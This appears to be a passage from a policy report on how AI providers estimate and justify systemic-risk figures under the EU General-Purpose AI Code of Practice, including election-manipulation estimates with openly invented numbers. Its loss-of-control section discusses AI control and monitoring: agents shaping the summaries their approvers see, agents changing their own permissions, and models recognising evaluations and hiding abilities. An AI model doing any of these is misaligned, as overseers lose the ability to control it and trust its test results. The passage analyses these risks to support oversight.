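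For harmful manipulation, dividing the harm into attack steps is less useful, because the damage may come from small effects on many people. A few broad factors can work better. Suppose a campaign reaches 5 million voters and changes the votes of between 0.2% and 2% of them. That is 10,000 to 100,000 votes, and because each one moves from one side to the other, the margin changes by 20,000 to 200,000. Suppose also that 2% of comparable elections had margins below the lower figure and 10% had margins below the higher one. In half of these, the favoured side would have won anyway, so the campaign has a 1% to 5% chance of changing the winner. (All these figures are invented.)

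A persuasion experiment could help estimate the share of votes changed, and election records give the margins of victory. The experiment would probably overstate the effect if opinions drift back before election day. This estimate also leaves out the manipulation of a few powerful officials and slower harms, such as a loss of trust in all news. For those, the evidence may support only a description of how the harm could happen and a wide estimated range.

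There are no past loss-of-control catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, and a low probability calculated from guesses would be more dangerous than no figure. STPA is a good starting point because it suits the analysis of a provider's own safeguards. It might reveal, for example, that the staff who approve an AI agent's actions see only a summary that the agent wrote. The provider can then set fixed requirements, such as barring agents from changing their own permissions, and test whether they are met.

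Numbers are still useful for parts of the system. If testers insert 200 harmful actions and a monitor catches all of them, the true miss rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to actions like those in the test, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were concerned that AI models may recognise when they are being evaluated. A safety case can combine the control analysis, the test results and any incidents, and state which claims depend on the AI model not hiding its abilities.

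### What providers use

Providers' published frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels", including one for harmful manipulation. Once a model reaches a relevant level, the framework calls for a safety case review before external release. In its risk reports, Anthropic draws on several kinds of evidence to reach a rating in words, such as "low".

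These documents describe pathways, but the two frameworks don't require a probability for each one. Jackson and colleagues observe that thresholds of this kind often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. The approach has a practical advantage, because a provider can test for a capability before release but can't observe the frequency of a catastrophe.

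Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has since outlined how its safety and security work aligns with the Code. But aligning with the Code doesn't make reports comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The evaluations have also focused on standard public release and paid less attention to programmes that give trusted users special access.

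The Code does require one numerical forecast, of when a provider will have an AI model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. The provider can give this as a range of dates or a probability distribution, for example, and must explain the assumptions behind it. Providers could estimate the probability of harm in the same way.

### Who decides whether a method is good enough

The provider makes the first choice of method. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, it must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for doing so. It would make sense for the people responsible for assurance to challenge the choice of method, since the risk owners may benefit from a quick release.

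The provider must then be able to justify its choice to the AI Office under Measure 10.1. For example, it could explain that it used the scenario method to rank four safeguards against known attacks, that two teams obtained the same ranking, and that it didn't rely on the total to show that the risk was below a limit. An official could check each of these claims. Saying only that other companies use the method would be a weak justification.

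For companies that have signed the Code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. The Commission sent requests for information on safety and security in late August 2026, and by October it was examining replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't imply that any company has broken the law.

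The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and can issue a formal alert about an AI model that may pose a systemic risk. Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to consult the panel when experts disagree about whether a method is state of the art. Consulting the panel would help most in areas where the AI Office lacks its own specialists, such as expert elicitation.

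The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce to apply the Code coherently. The AI Office chairs it, and its rules of procedure are published in a handbook, the Vademecum. The Taskforce is well suited to agreeing on common definitions and probability bands, but not to deciding whether its members' methods are adequate, because those members are the regulated companies.

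At its July meeting, the Taskforce discussed clauses that let a provider go further with an AI model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. CADE reports that the AI Office wanted providers to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A provider that relies on one needs a method that can estimate how much risk its own model adds to the risk the competitor's model already causes. A capability threshold can't provide this estimate.

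Outside evaluators could provide a further check. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about their qualifications and independence. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both help a developer with a risk model and later audit it. This rule could be hard to follow because so few people have built a risk model.

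If the Commission fines a provider over its risk analysis, the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which have full power to review the fine. Judges might then have to decide what "state-of-the-art" risk modelling means.
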